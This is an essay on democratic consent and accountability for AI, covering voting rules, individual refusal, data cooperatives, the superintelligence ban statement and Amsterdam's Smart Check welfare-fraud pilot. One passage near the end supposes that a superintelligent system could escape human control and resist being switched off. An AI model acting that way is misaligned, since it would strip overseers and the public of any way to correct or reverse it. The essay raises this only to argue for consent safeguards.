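In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) examine what government rules on AI let an affected person do. The title refers to the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between formal rules and institutions (niti) and what those institutions deliver to people (nyaya). The researchers distinguish a duty that an agency owes within the government from a right that a person can invoke. For any rule, they also ask who is affected, what harm the government tracks, where people can complain and who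 has authority to correct the harm. The first two answers inform the government, but an affected person can act only on the last two.

Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, five before the state published an AI plan in July 2026 and four afterwards. They also used an AI model, with human review, to help classify 49 governance documents from 19 states. In North Carolina, rules that make the government's AI systems visible to the state were already in force, but protections designed to let people challenge and correct AI decisions were still advisory.

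The state's rule on notice directs agencies to tell anyone an AI system may affect, but it expressly creates no enforceable right. If an agency used AI to assess a benefits claim without telling the claimant, a senior official could reprimand the agency, but the claimant could not use the rule to demand notice. She might still appeal under ordinary benefits law, though perhaps without knowing that AI was involved.

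American federal policy has a similar weakness. Gaikwad and colleagues report that a 2024 memorandum required notice, a chance to opt out, human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept appeal and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out, and people can hardly appeal against a use of AI they don't know about. They also cite research on Canada's register of federal AI systems, which found that the register lets people see that a department uses a certain system but gives them no way to contest what the system did.

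Gaikwad and colleagues warn that inventories and public plans may build trust in a government's use of AI before people have any binding way to challenge it. They present this as a risk to test rather than an established effect, and North Carolina has assigned officials and dates to the missing protections. Their method examines what rules permit, so it cannot show whether people would use a right if they had one. But it does identify a gap in the Anthropic and OpenAI exercises, where participants knew which company to write to but no rule obliged it to answer them or correct anything.

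### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that wider participation needs a justification because it takes money and time and may lead to worse-informed decisions. It would be justified if AI exercised coercive power, had pervasive effects on people's lives or drew them into a shared system of cooperation, but he denies that AI itself adds any of these. A welfare algorithm, for example, is coercive because the welfare office using it already was. Himmelreich does not oppose democratic control of AI, but he favours deliberation and repairing existing democratic institutions over involving more people in design. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* similarly favours public institutions, arguing that legislatures, treaties and the public should decide whether AI may identify bombing targets.

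Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that participation takes considerable resources and that more of it is not always better, and they would involve representative groups instead of everyone. But they argue that AI coerces people in a broader sense, because hospitals, banks and courts now rely on it and nobody can live a normal life without being subject to it. This stretches the word "coerce", since nobody can easily live without electricity either, and most people accept regulation of the grid without asking to help design power stations.

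Their second and stronger reply is that a system's effects on people's lives cannot be attributed to society alone, because developers build values into its design. For example, a developer may have to choose between a hiring tool that selects men and women at equal rates and one that makes equally few mistakes about each. Legislatures rarely settle such questions, so in practice the developer does. This shows that somebody other than the developer should influence the choice, though a regulator that had to explain its decisions might do as well as a panel of job seekers.

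Himmelreich's point about the burden of participation is most persuasive when an organisation can discard what people say, because participants then give up their time for an uncertain benefit. Maas and Moreno Inglés want an independent person in the design process. This would cost more than a survey, but that person could make the developer explain why it had ignored participants.

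## Individual refusal and equal votes

Someone with no say in an AI system's design may still be able to refuse it. Consent lets each person decide for herself, while an equal vote gives her a small share in a decision that applies to everyone. Suppose the 100 residents of an apartment building are considering a camera that recognises their faces and unlocks the front door. One resident can stop it if everyone must consent, but if a majority decides, up to 49 may have to walk past a camera they voted against.

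### The cost of giving everyone a veto

A large group will seldom agree unanimously, even if each member nearly always says yes. If each of n people refuses with probability 0.01, independently of the others, they all agree with probability 0.99 to the power n. That is about 37% for the 100 residents and under 1% for a group of 500. Neighbours who discuss a proposal tend to accept or refuse it together, which makes unanimous agreement somewhat more likely. Relaxing the rule helps far more. If only 98% of the 500 had to agree, the proposal would pass about 99% of the time.

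People also refuse in order to bargain. The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built this into the theory of voting rules in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine someone choosing a voting rule before she knows which side she will be on in later votes. She expects two kinds of cost, and both depend on how many people have to agree:

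- **External costs** are the harm she suffers from other people's decisions. They fall as the required number rises, and reach zero at unanimity because she can veto anything that would harm her.
- **Decision-making costs** are the time and effort that agreement takes. They rise with the required number, and very steeply near unanimity.

She adds the two together and picks the rule with the lowest total. The steep rise comes from hold-outs. Under majority rule, if one resident demands too much for her vote, the others can turn to someone else. Under unanimity, they need every vote, so a resident who likes the camera could refuse it until her neighbours agreed to pay her service charge, and so could each of the other 99.

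Buchanan and Tullock write in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that some towns let any 20% of nearby property owners block an exception to the zoning rules. A builder therefore needs the agreement of 80%, which is much easier to get than 100% because no single owner can hold out for a large payment.

The best rule depends on what is at stake. When a decision could take away someone's established rights, her external costs stay high until nearly everyone has to agree, so she may want a rule close to unanimity. The residents might sensibly choose the colour of the lobby by majority but require each occupant's consent for a camera inside her flat. They cannot use the model to calculate the exact percentage who must agree, because nobody knows how to measure the harm of an unwanted camera and the time spent in a long meeting on the same scale.

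### Unanimity and the status quo

A veto protects a resident against new decisions, but not against the existing situation, which continues when residents can't agree. If burglars keep getting in and 99 residents want the camera, one refusal leaves the 99 with a door they consider unsafe. Buchanan and Tullock answer that people who gain from a change can pay the others to accept it. But this may mean that victims pay whoever is harming them. In the example in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a factory's smoke dirties the surrounding homes, and everyone could agree to tax the homeowners and subsidise the factory to install cleaner equipment. The homeowners would pay because the factory's owner was content with things as they were.

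In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969), the American political scientist Douglas Rae counted a voter as disappointed both when a change she wants fails and when one she opposes passes. He assumed that each member of a committee is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the rest. For a committee of five, this gives the following probabilities for any one member.

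| Votes needed to pass | A change she wants fails | A change she opposes passes | She gets her way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.6% | 15.6% | 68.8% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 3.1% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 46.9% | 0% | 53.1% |

A unanimity rule protects a voter from every change she opposes, but almost half the time it leaves her with a status quo she wants to change. Simple majority rule disappoints her least often overall. *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (Taylor, 1969) proves the general result.

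Rae noted that a conservative would give more weight to unwanted change than to unwanted stability. The table shows how much more weight would justify a stricter rule. A conservative who thinks an unwanted change is twice as bad as missing a wanted change should prefer to require four votes. She should insist on unanimity only if she thinks it is more than four times as bad. Rae (1975) later concluded that a universal right of consent is impossible. In the apartment building, either the camera goes up without one resident's consent or the old door stays without the consent of the other 99.

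Simple majority therefore matches individuals' wishes best under certain conditions:

- There are only two options. With three, a majority may prefer A to B, another B to C and another C to A, so that no option beats both of the others.
- Everyone cares equally about the outcome.
- An unwanted change is no worse than a missed one.
- Each person is equally likely to be on either side, and one person's vote tells you nothing about another's.

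The last condition is stricter than necessary. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, allow people's wishes to be related and to differ in strength. Majority rule is still best if a person who strongly wants something can expect others to want it too, as when a military threat makes everyone favour more defence spending. It may not be best if people in small minorities tend to care more than the people who outvote them. Asking everyone how much they care would not solve this, because people would exaggerate. They show that in that case everyone might do better, on average, under a rule that decides by coin toss unless one side has a large enough majority.

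Few people would let a coin toss decide a question about a camera, but the result shows whom majority rule serves badly. Deaf users who lose every vote on captions, for example, can predict which side they will be on, and they care more about the outcome than the users who outvote them.

### Refusals that can and cannot be separated

The residents do not have to choose between a veto and a vote if each of them can refuse separately. A refusal is divisible when the person who refuses can be left out while everyone else goes ahead. For example, a voice actor can keep her recordings out of a training dataset without stopping other actors from contributing theirs. A refusal is indivisible when it must either stop the project for everyone or have no effect. The small hospital that criminals could attack with a new AI model remains at risk even if it does not buy the model.

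When a system can exclude the people who refuse and still serve everyone else, a vote is usually the wrong method, because 99 residents have no need to put their neighbour's face in a database. If the system must cover everyone or no one, requiring each person's consent would let one person decide for all, so the group needs some way to decide collectively. Bachmann and colleagues accordingly treat whether to build an AI system for a given use as the first collective decision in its development, and ask for special attention to effects on outsiders.

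In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons criticizes most proposals for governing AI for never asking whether it should be used at all in a field such as child protection. His example from Kentucky shows why that question should come early. The state withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud, but social workers had already lost skills because of automation. A claimant who had refused assessment by the system would still have met a less skilled social worker. Bogiatzis-Gibbons wants citizens to control decisions about where AI is used, through citizens' assemblies among other means, though he accepts that states are very unlikely to give foreigners a vote.

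Design often determines whether one person can refuse a system that others accept. If the building keeps an ordinary lock beside the camera, residents can choose between them. But a camera pointed at the only entrance films everyone who approaches, including those who never registered their faces. A second entrance without a camera would let them avoid being filmed, but the building's owner may not want to pay for one.

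### What other people's data reveal

Some refusals look divisible but protect less than they seem to. Pistilli and Trevelin cite the case of Target, an American retailer that used purchases such as unscented products, vitamins and cotton balls to predict which of its customers were pregnant. Target could learn the pattern from women who had signed up for its baby gift registry and apply it to women who had told it nothing. If one of those women had kept her records out of the training data, the prediction about her would hardly have changed. Differential privacy would not have helped her either, because it hides whether her data were included, not what can be inferred about her from other people's data.

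Target still needed to know what she bought, so she could have protected herself by paying cash. It is harder to avoid being identified through relatives' DNA. Erlich and colleagues estimated in 2018 that, with a genealogy database of about 1.3 million people, around 60% of searches for Americans of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. Investigators can use such a match to identify someone who has never taken a DNA test.

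Others can learn something about a person from her refusal. Suppose 20 of an insurer's 100 drivers are dangerous, and the insurer offers a discount to anyone who accepts a tracking device. Seventy of the 80 careful drivers accept, but only two of the dangerous ones do. Of the 28 who refuse, 18 are dangerous, or 64%, so the insurer has a reason to charge all 28 more. A careful driver who refused because she values her privacy then pays more too. Only a rule that stops the insurer from using refusals this way would restore her choice, and she cannot make that rule alone.

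### Pateman's argument that consent requires participation

In *The Problem of Political Obligation* (1979), the British political theorist Carole Pateman argued that equal participation makes real consent to authority possible. If people are naturally free and equal, nobody has authority over them by birth, so they have an obligation to obey only if they take it on themselves. People usually take on obligations by promising, and someone who makes a promise decides what she is promising. In Pateman's view, a citizen who votes for a representative decides much less, because she promises to obey laws that other people will write and gives up her own judgement until the next election. Pateman concluded that citizens create their own obligations only when they take part directly in making the decisions that bind them. She said in an interview, *Reflecting on Fifty Years of Democratic Theory*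 (Pateman and Smith, 2019), that "for proper political obligation, you have to have a participatory democracy".

The argument applies quite well to an AI company's terms of service. A user who clicks "accept" agrees to terms that the company wrote and can usually change. If users wrote the terms together, each would understand them better and would have had a chance to change them before agreeing. Pateman would probably still be dissatisfied with an exercise like Anthropic's or OpenAI's, since she says in the same interview that good discussion achieves little if the structures of authority don't change.

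One objection is that voting is different from consenting to the result. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Medical vs Democratic Consent* (2011) points out that when "the people" choose a policy, some of them chose a different one. Nobody checks that voters are informed, either, as a surgeon must with a patient. The philosopher Peter Singer argued, however, that voting would be pointless if nobody accepted the result, so it is reasonable to assume that voters accept it. Ramelet (2020), in *Why Voting Does Not Imply Consenting*, answers that people vote for many reasons, and only they can say whether they consent. In 2017, for example, many French citizens said they had voted for Emmanuel Macron only to stop Marine Le Pen. Similarly, a resident who expects the camera to be approved may vote against it simply because voting is her only chance to prevent it.

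According to the bibliography at civilresistance.info, Pateman held that minorities may refuse or withdraw their consent, and she does not claim that the outvoted have consented. Her position is therefore consistent, but it brings back the problem of indivisible decisions. Although a minority that refuses a company's new terms can leave the service, one that refuses the camera still has to use the front door. Equal participation therefore improves consent where people can leave, and makes overruling them fairer where they cannot.

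### Unions, Indigenous peoples and data cooperatives

A group can vote on terms and still leave each member free to decline them. The American performers' union SAG-AFTRA has done this for AI voices. Its 2024 agreements with the companies Replica Studios and Narrativ let actors choose whether to take part and give them some say over how their voices are used. Pistilli and Trevelin think it is unclear how far these terms will protect actors. Some prominent voice actors complained that nobody had asked them about the Replica agreement, while the union said that affected members had approved it.

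In July 2025 the union's members approved a contract with video game companies by 95% to 5%. Under the contract, a company needs a performer's consent to use a digital replica of her, and performers can suspend their consent to new material during a strike. An actor who withdraws consent alone loses work to her colleagues, but a company cannot easily replace all the actors who withdraw it together. The 5% who voted against the contract have to work under it, but each can still refuse to let a company replicate her voice.

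Indigenous peoples have claimed a stronger form of collective consent, partly because research on some members can harm all of them. From 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai tribe, who understood that it was for diabetes research. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. The migration findings contradicted the Havasupai's own account of their origins, and they were as much about members who had never given blood as about those who had. In 2010 the university returned the samples and paid $700,000 to 41 members.

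The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, therefore call for Indigenous peoples to have authority over data about them. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, applies this to speech recordings from about 2,500 people. It used them to build its own speech recognition software and licenses data only for uses that benefit Māori. Group control can prevent harms that individual consent does not, but it also gives power to whoever speaks for the group. A Māori speaker who wants a foreign company to have a recording of her voice can make a new one, but a Havasupai member who shares her DNA also reveals something about relatives who object.

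In the Swiss health data cooperative MIDATA, each member has one vote on how to run the organisation and decides which research projects may use her records. This arrangement suits data that researchers cannot get elsewhere, but it gives members little bargaining power if a company can train an equally good model on the records of people who never joined.

### The demand for public consent to superintelligence

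None of these arrangements covers a system whose risks fall on people who contributed no data and never use it. In October 2025 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI vastly more capable than humans. The ban would remain until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and the result controllable, and until there was "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the AI pioneer Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

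Requiring public buy-in as well as scientific agreement recognizes that the decision is not only technical. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence would be controllable, people could object to what it would do to their work or to who would control it. The condition does not give everyone a veto, which would let any one of eight billion people block the decision. It resembles the large majority that, in Buchanan and Tullock's terms, people might want for decisions that could cost them their basic rights.

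Without a ban, the rule is close to the opposite of unanimity. Rae uses "individual initiative" for a rule that lets one member's approval impose a policy on everyone. Buchanan and Tullock expect such a rule to produce too much of whatever it allows, because whoever acts gets the benefits but bears only part of the burden. The veto calculation also applies to decisions to go ahead. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of going ahead with a dangerous system, the chance of at least one doing so would be 64%.

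The statement does not define strong buy-in or specify whose it must be. Signatures cannot establish it, since signatories select themselves. A poll published with the statement gives better evidence of opinion at the time. Participants in a forum discussion of *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) quoted the poll's findings that only 5% supported fast, unregulated development and that 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it had been proven safe. But the poll covered only Americans, and answering a poll question takes less thought than most people would want to give a decision of this size. An assembly chosen by lot, followed by a referendum, would be a better test, though one country's referendum could not give permission on behalf of another.

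Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* calls the ban futile and potentially dangerous. Individuals also could not opt out of a worldwide ban, even if a superintelligent system's discoveries might have saved their lives. Rae's analysis applies here too, because a ban that only a very large majority could lift would favour people who prefer a world without superintelligence. That bias is easier to defend if the feared harm is permanent and the benefits would only be delayed, although they would come too late for some people.

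### What accountability owes to people who lose a vote

The residents who voted for the camera do not have to answer to those who voted against it, but the building's managers and the company that runs the camera can answer to both. Opponents especially need reasons, because a supporter can see the camera as her own choice, while an opponent who proposed a stronger lock has only the managers' explanation of why they did not offer that option.

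The terms of the proposal also matter more to the residents who lost the vote. If the managers said before the vote that they would delete footage after a week and never give it to the landlord, the vote approved only a camera run on those terms. The managers should have to hold a new vote before they keep the footage for a year, and any resident should be able to have someone check the deletion records.

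The result of a vote can also harm some people far more than others. A resident hiding from her violent former partner may be in danger if he gets hold of the camera's records. Buchanan and Tullock observe that an outvoted minority ordinarily cannot claim compensation. The building could still pay for a separate entrance or keep her out of the records. Giving her only money would be a poor substitute if it left her no safer.

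People who lose a vote also need a realistic chance of winning a later one. Ramelet cites a study of many countries by Anderson and colleagues (2005), which found that people whose side lost an election were less content with their political system but kept faith in it, at least while they believed they could win next time. The building could therefore schedule another vote for a year later and publish how often the camera had failed or locked someone out.

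A second vote is useful only if people can still reverse the first decision. The residents can take down a camera, but people may be unable to switch off a superintelligent system that has escaped human control. Those who had voted against building it could not undo the decision with a later vote, and there might be no one left with the power to compensate them. They have to be protected before the decision, through a higher threshold for approval and an independent check of the evidence that the system is safe.

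## Four goals in one system: Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam developed and tested Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city documented the model, tested it for bias and consulted a council of welfare recipients, which asked the city to stop. The city went ahead, then ended the project after a trial on real applicants. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw examined the project, and the Pulitzer Center carries their article, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

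The city wanted to avoid repeating the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. For years the national tax authority had wrongly accused parents of childcare benefits fraud, and it had used an algorithm to pick out suspects. It demanded that they repay their benefits in full, often tens of thousands of euros, which pushed some families into poverty. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. According to Verfassungsblog (2021), the highest administrative court only began to consider in 2019 whether these demands were proportionate. The government resigned in 2021. The number of victims is uncertain. The reporters' article gives nearly 35,000 parents, but Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the finance ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 people as victims. Redress is still incomplete.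 EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that a promised review of cases in which children were taken from affected families would not happen for now. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), addressed to the responsible minister, says that in November a court held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent.

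### Design and outside review

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to an investigator. The investigator may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, but an investigation can delay money that people urgently need. The city designed Smart Check to do the caseworker's initial check. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

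The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. It left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that a risk score above 0.56 sent the application to an investigator. The city chose a type of model that lets people see how each characteristic affects the score. This made Smart Check easier to audit than most machine-learning systems, but could not correct faults in the training data. Those data came from 3,400 past investigations, so the model could learn any prejudices that had influenced them. They also contained far too many suspicious cases, with more than half labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

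The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, found the reviews and consultations encouraging, and to that extent they made it easier for the city to continue.

### The Participation Council's objection

The Participation Council, an advisory body of welfare recipients and organisations representing them, was much more sceptical. Officials presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. Its members persuaded the officials to use fewer characteristics and to exclude age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

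Arithmetic supports part of this argument. If officials flag 7% of applicants and 3% have committed fraud, at least four of every seven people they flag have not committed fraud, even if officials catch everyone who has and treat all groups alike. The city could answer that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt if nobody corrects them early.

The council had no power to stop the project. A city ordinance, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Vaststellen van de Verordening op de Participatieraad* (2015), set its powers. The director of the welfare department had to keep the council informed, and the mayor and aldermen had to expressly weigh its advice, but they did not have to explain why they rejected it. Welfare recipients also did not have an equal say. The mayor and aldermen appointed the council's members, normally on the council's own nomination, and at most 15 members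 represented about 35,000 recipients.

After sending the letter, the council stopped taking part. De Koning thinks the council would never have supported Smart Check, because the group had "too much emotion" about the benefits system. But the council's letter made an argument about rights and proportionality that the city could have answered. By leaving, the members gave up their influence on later choices. If they had stayed, the city might have presented their involvement as support. The city has come close to doing so anyway. Open Research Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, written for city staff, credits the council with "valuable input" on Smart Check and omits its request to stop.

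### Bias tests before and after reweighting

In May 2022 the city tested the first version of the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the people it flagged, with no consequences for them. Dutch municipalities already record residents' sex and nationality, so the city could compare groups without asking applicants for this information and without losing anyone who would have refused to give it.

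The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of those with it. People with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with Western ones, and men were 14% more likely than women. Dutch applicants fared worse on a different measure, the share of flagged applicants who had done nothing to justify the flag, which was 39.6% for them and 33.3% for the others. Officials had to choose between the measures because the test results could not show which one to use.

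The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications worth investigating, they gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities and more to applicants with Western ones. They did the reverse for applications that raised no concern. The gap between nationalities almost disappeared in tests, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers did not try to correct the bias against men, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

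Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that equal results by nationality could hide unfairness to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. Officials could have tested the results for that group, but not for every combination of traits, because many combinations would include too few people to test.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran for about three months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time, people the model flagged could be investigated.

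Applicants apparently could not refuse screening by the model. The city says in *Researchworthiness*, its public description of the model in the Algorithm Register, that all applications went through Smart Check, and it mentions no way to opt out. People who needed welfare could hardly avoid the model by not applying. The city could have let caseworkers screen anyone who refused, but then it would have tested the model only on willing applicants, and investigators might have become suspicious of the others. Employees checked each flagged application and made the final decision, which the applicant could appeal. But an applicant whom investigators cleared after a stressful delay would probably have had no decision to appeal.

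The pilot failed on both of the city's main aims. Smart Check led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. It was also biased in the opposite direction from the first version. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants.

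| Who or what selected applications | Nationality at greater risk of a wrongful flag | Sex at greater risk of a wrongful flag |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

Lighthouse suspects that the model flagged too many people because its threshold was too low, which the city could have fixed by raising it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may have contributed. If half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of the men, a 22% difference would mean that it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. So the pilot gave the city good reason to worry, but was probably too small to show whether the model discriminated.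 De Koning said that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination.

The published accounts also differ on what the pilot compared. According to the reporters' article, a person reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes in its account of its methods that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' check. If the model did replace that check, nobody can tell whether caseworkers would have treated these applicants more fairly.

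Outsiders know this much because the city was unusually open. When Lighthouse Reports requested the code and documents in January 2023, the city supplied them immediately. Data protection law prevented it from releasing individual applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests, city staff ran them on the records, and the reporters received only totals. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind that Lighthouse knows of. The arrangement protected applicants' privacy, but the reporters had to trust the city's figures. City staff also could not fully reproduce some of their own earlier results, although Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

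### Who answered for the model

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, told the elected city council he had decided to stop the pilot. Members of the project team had wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model. Groot Wassink later said it would have been very difficult for him to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that some parties would rightly have criticised him. The bias tests therefore helped hold the city to account, because he expected to have to defend the results before people who could damage him politically.

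The city council had much less influence over the decision to begin. Its members first heard about the pilot in March 2023, the month it was due to start, after the city had worked on the model for years. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said the council was "being informed" instead of voting on the system. Nobody told councillors exactly what the project cost. The city later gave reporters an estimate of about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

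Because of the tests, officials had to answer for whether Smart Check met the city's standard of fairness, but not for choosing that standard or building the model. The city also did not correct its public claims after the pilot. In its register entry, last changed in September 2025, the city marks Smart Check as out of use but still claims that the model treats groups more equally and selects applications better than staff do.

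In January 2024, two months after the pilot ended, the city abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) cites an evaluation that found the council was not working properly, and nothing in the decision connects the abolition to Smart Check. Recipients had no official council for a year, until Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) created a successor that can also only advise. Former members may not join, which the city justifies as giving other people a turn, so the new council has no members who remember how the city treated the previous council's advice. In October 2025 the city also opened seats to people who are neither recipients nor their representatives, while aiming to reserve at least six of the 12 seats for recipients and representatives, according to Gemeente Amsterdam (2025).

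### Whether the safeguards worked

On a favourable reading, the safeguards succeeded. The city tried the model on a limited number of people, found that it didn't work and dropped it. Victims of the childcare scandal waited years for comparable action, though the Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) concluded that legal safeguards had eventually worked there too. Amsterdam also stopped without a court order, whereas the national government used SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, until a court halted it in 2020 after civil rights groups sued. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) lists the SyRI case.

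The tests also exposed bias among the caseworkers, which the city had not been looking for. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping the project meant returning to that biased process. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agrees that the old process discriminated and adds that the council had always said so. Her answer weakens the suggestion that recipients simply preferred human officials to a machine.

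Amsterdam was far from typical, so its case cannot show how often such safeguards succeed. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether its own fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there is still little evidence about how public-sector AI behaves in practice. One abandoned pilot also cannot show that no fair version was possible. But it is enough to disprove the assumption that a model that passes its bias tests will stay fair in use.

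De Zwart and IJmker read the case differently. De Zwart says that the city used every recommended tool and still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". IJmker worries that the many protocols obscured political questions, such as when profiling people is justified. On this view, the city spent years measuring whether Smart Check distributed suspicion fairly among applicants without first deciding whether an algorithm should cast suspicion on them at all.

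If the pilot had succeeded, with Smart Check flagging fewer people and making equally few mistakes about each group, the city would have had good reason to expand it. The Participation Council's objection to using such a system on everyone to find a small minority would still have applied. The city stopped because the model failed the city's test, not because officials accepted the recipients' argument. The critics are therefore right that testing did not settle the question recipients had raised. The results were still relevant to that question, because whether a system is proportionate depends partly on how many innocent people it flags.

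The failure eventually brought the city closer to the council's position. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had supported the project, said in 2025 that the city would no longer use AI to evaluate welfare applicants. De Zwart asks why the city doesn't instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Testing a fraud model for bias could not have shown whether that was a better use of the money.

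## Choosing which goal gives way

Because Smart Check failed, Amsterdam's officials never had to make a final choice between the city's fairness standard and the recipients' objections. In a simpler, hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI model to look for tumours in lung scans. When doctors discover that the model was wrong, the hospital stores the scan, the model's answer and the patient's medical record in an error log. The model missed one man's tumour, and his widow wants to know whether it often misses tumours like his. An outside auditor could tell her after reading the whole log, but patients gave the hospital their records for treatment. Some refuse to let the auditor read them, and others have died and can't be asked. The patients' association wants patients to vote on who may see the log. The law leaves the decision to the hospital.

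### Four views of which goal comes first

Kun sees little general conflict between accountability and other principles, but he makes an exception for disclosures that compromise privacy, and the log falls under it. He says conflicts also arise because people rank values differently, and cites Jakesch and colleagues (2022), who found that AI practitioners' priorities can differ from the public's.

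Some scholars go further and treat accountability as a master virtue. Lechterman, who cites the computer scientist Virginia Dignum as an example, says they consider AI accountable when all its features can be justified to everyone concerned. By that definition, the hospital cannot become more accountable by wronging its patients. But the widow and the patients who refuse both count among those concerned, and the definition doesn't settle whose objection should prevail.

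Lechterman himself gives accountability the narrower role of checking whether people comply with standards that must come from elsewhere. He points out that officials who faithfully carry out a genocidal regime's orders are, in many respects, accountable. An auditor could likewise tell the widow that the model misses 4% of tumours and that the hospital allows 5%, but not whether 5% is acceptable. Lechterman thinks many such questions need input from affected communities and fair public deliberation. Consent can also supply standards, as the voice actor's licence did. Standards need not always come first, though, because Lechterman allows that explaining their conduct can help people discover which standards they need. The hospital might set a limit for missed tumours in non-smokers only after finding a problem in the log.

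Singh treats consent as the foundation because asking for it recognises other people's autonomy. Ideally, he writes, anyone whom an action might harm must consent to it. For example, a software agent would need the friends' agreement before posting a picture of its user with them. At the hospital, this requirement would protect the patients who refuse. But keeping the log closed might harm future patients, who have not consented to that either, so the hospital cannot meet Singh's ideal either way. Singh also reports the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's objection to John Locke's idea that people tacitly consent to a government by living under it. Since people who never agreed are governed in the same way as those who did, Pitkin thought it more useful to ask whether the government deserves obedience. Similarly, the hospital would do better to explain why the audit is justified than to claim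 that patients accepted it by coming in for a scan.

Mushkani and colleagues put participation first. They argue for a "Right to AI", under which the people and communities that AI affects can help govern it. Besides having a right to an explanation and to challenge a decision, people would help set a system's objectives and decide which risks are acceptable. One of their reasons is that society produces the data, as the patients produced the log. In healthcare, they would let communities set the overall values while specialists guide the technical details. They concede that participation cannot solve every problem of oversight and may amplify local biases. For example, patients with common illnesses could vote to publish descriptions of errors that would identify the one patient with a rare illness.

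### Ranking, weighing, thresholds and redesign

These views leave open how much of one goal the hospital should give up for another. The simplest answer is a strict ranking, in which the higher goal always takes priority. *Formal Raising* (2026), which proposes a way to build ethical rules into AI, gives the example of an attacker who asks where someone is. Protecting life ranks above truthfulness, so the system should lie. The system still records the lie as a violation of truthfulness. If two actions violate exactly the same rules, it reports that it cannot decide.

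If the hospital ranked consent first, the auditor would read only the files of patients who agreed. The audit would leave out people who had died before anyone asked them, and so would miss many of the model's worst errors. If the hospital ranked accountability first, the auditor could read every file, even to learn something trivial. Recording each violation would at least make the hospital acknowledge that it had opened a file against a patient's wishes. Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, criticise this winner-takes-all approach for leaving no room for a balanced solution.

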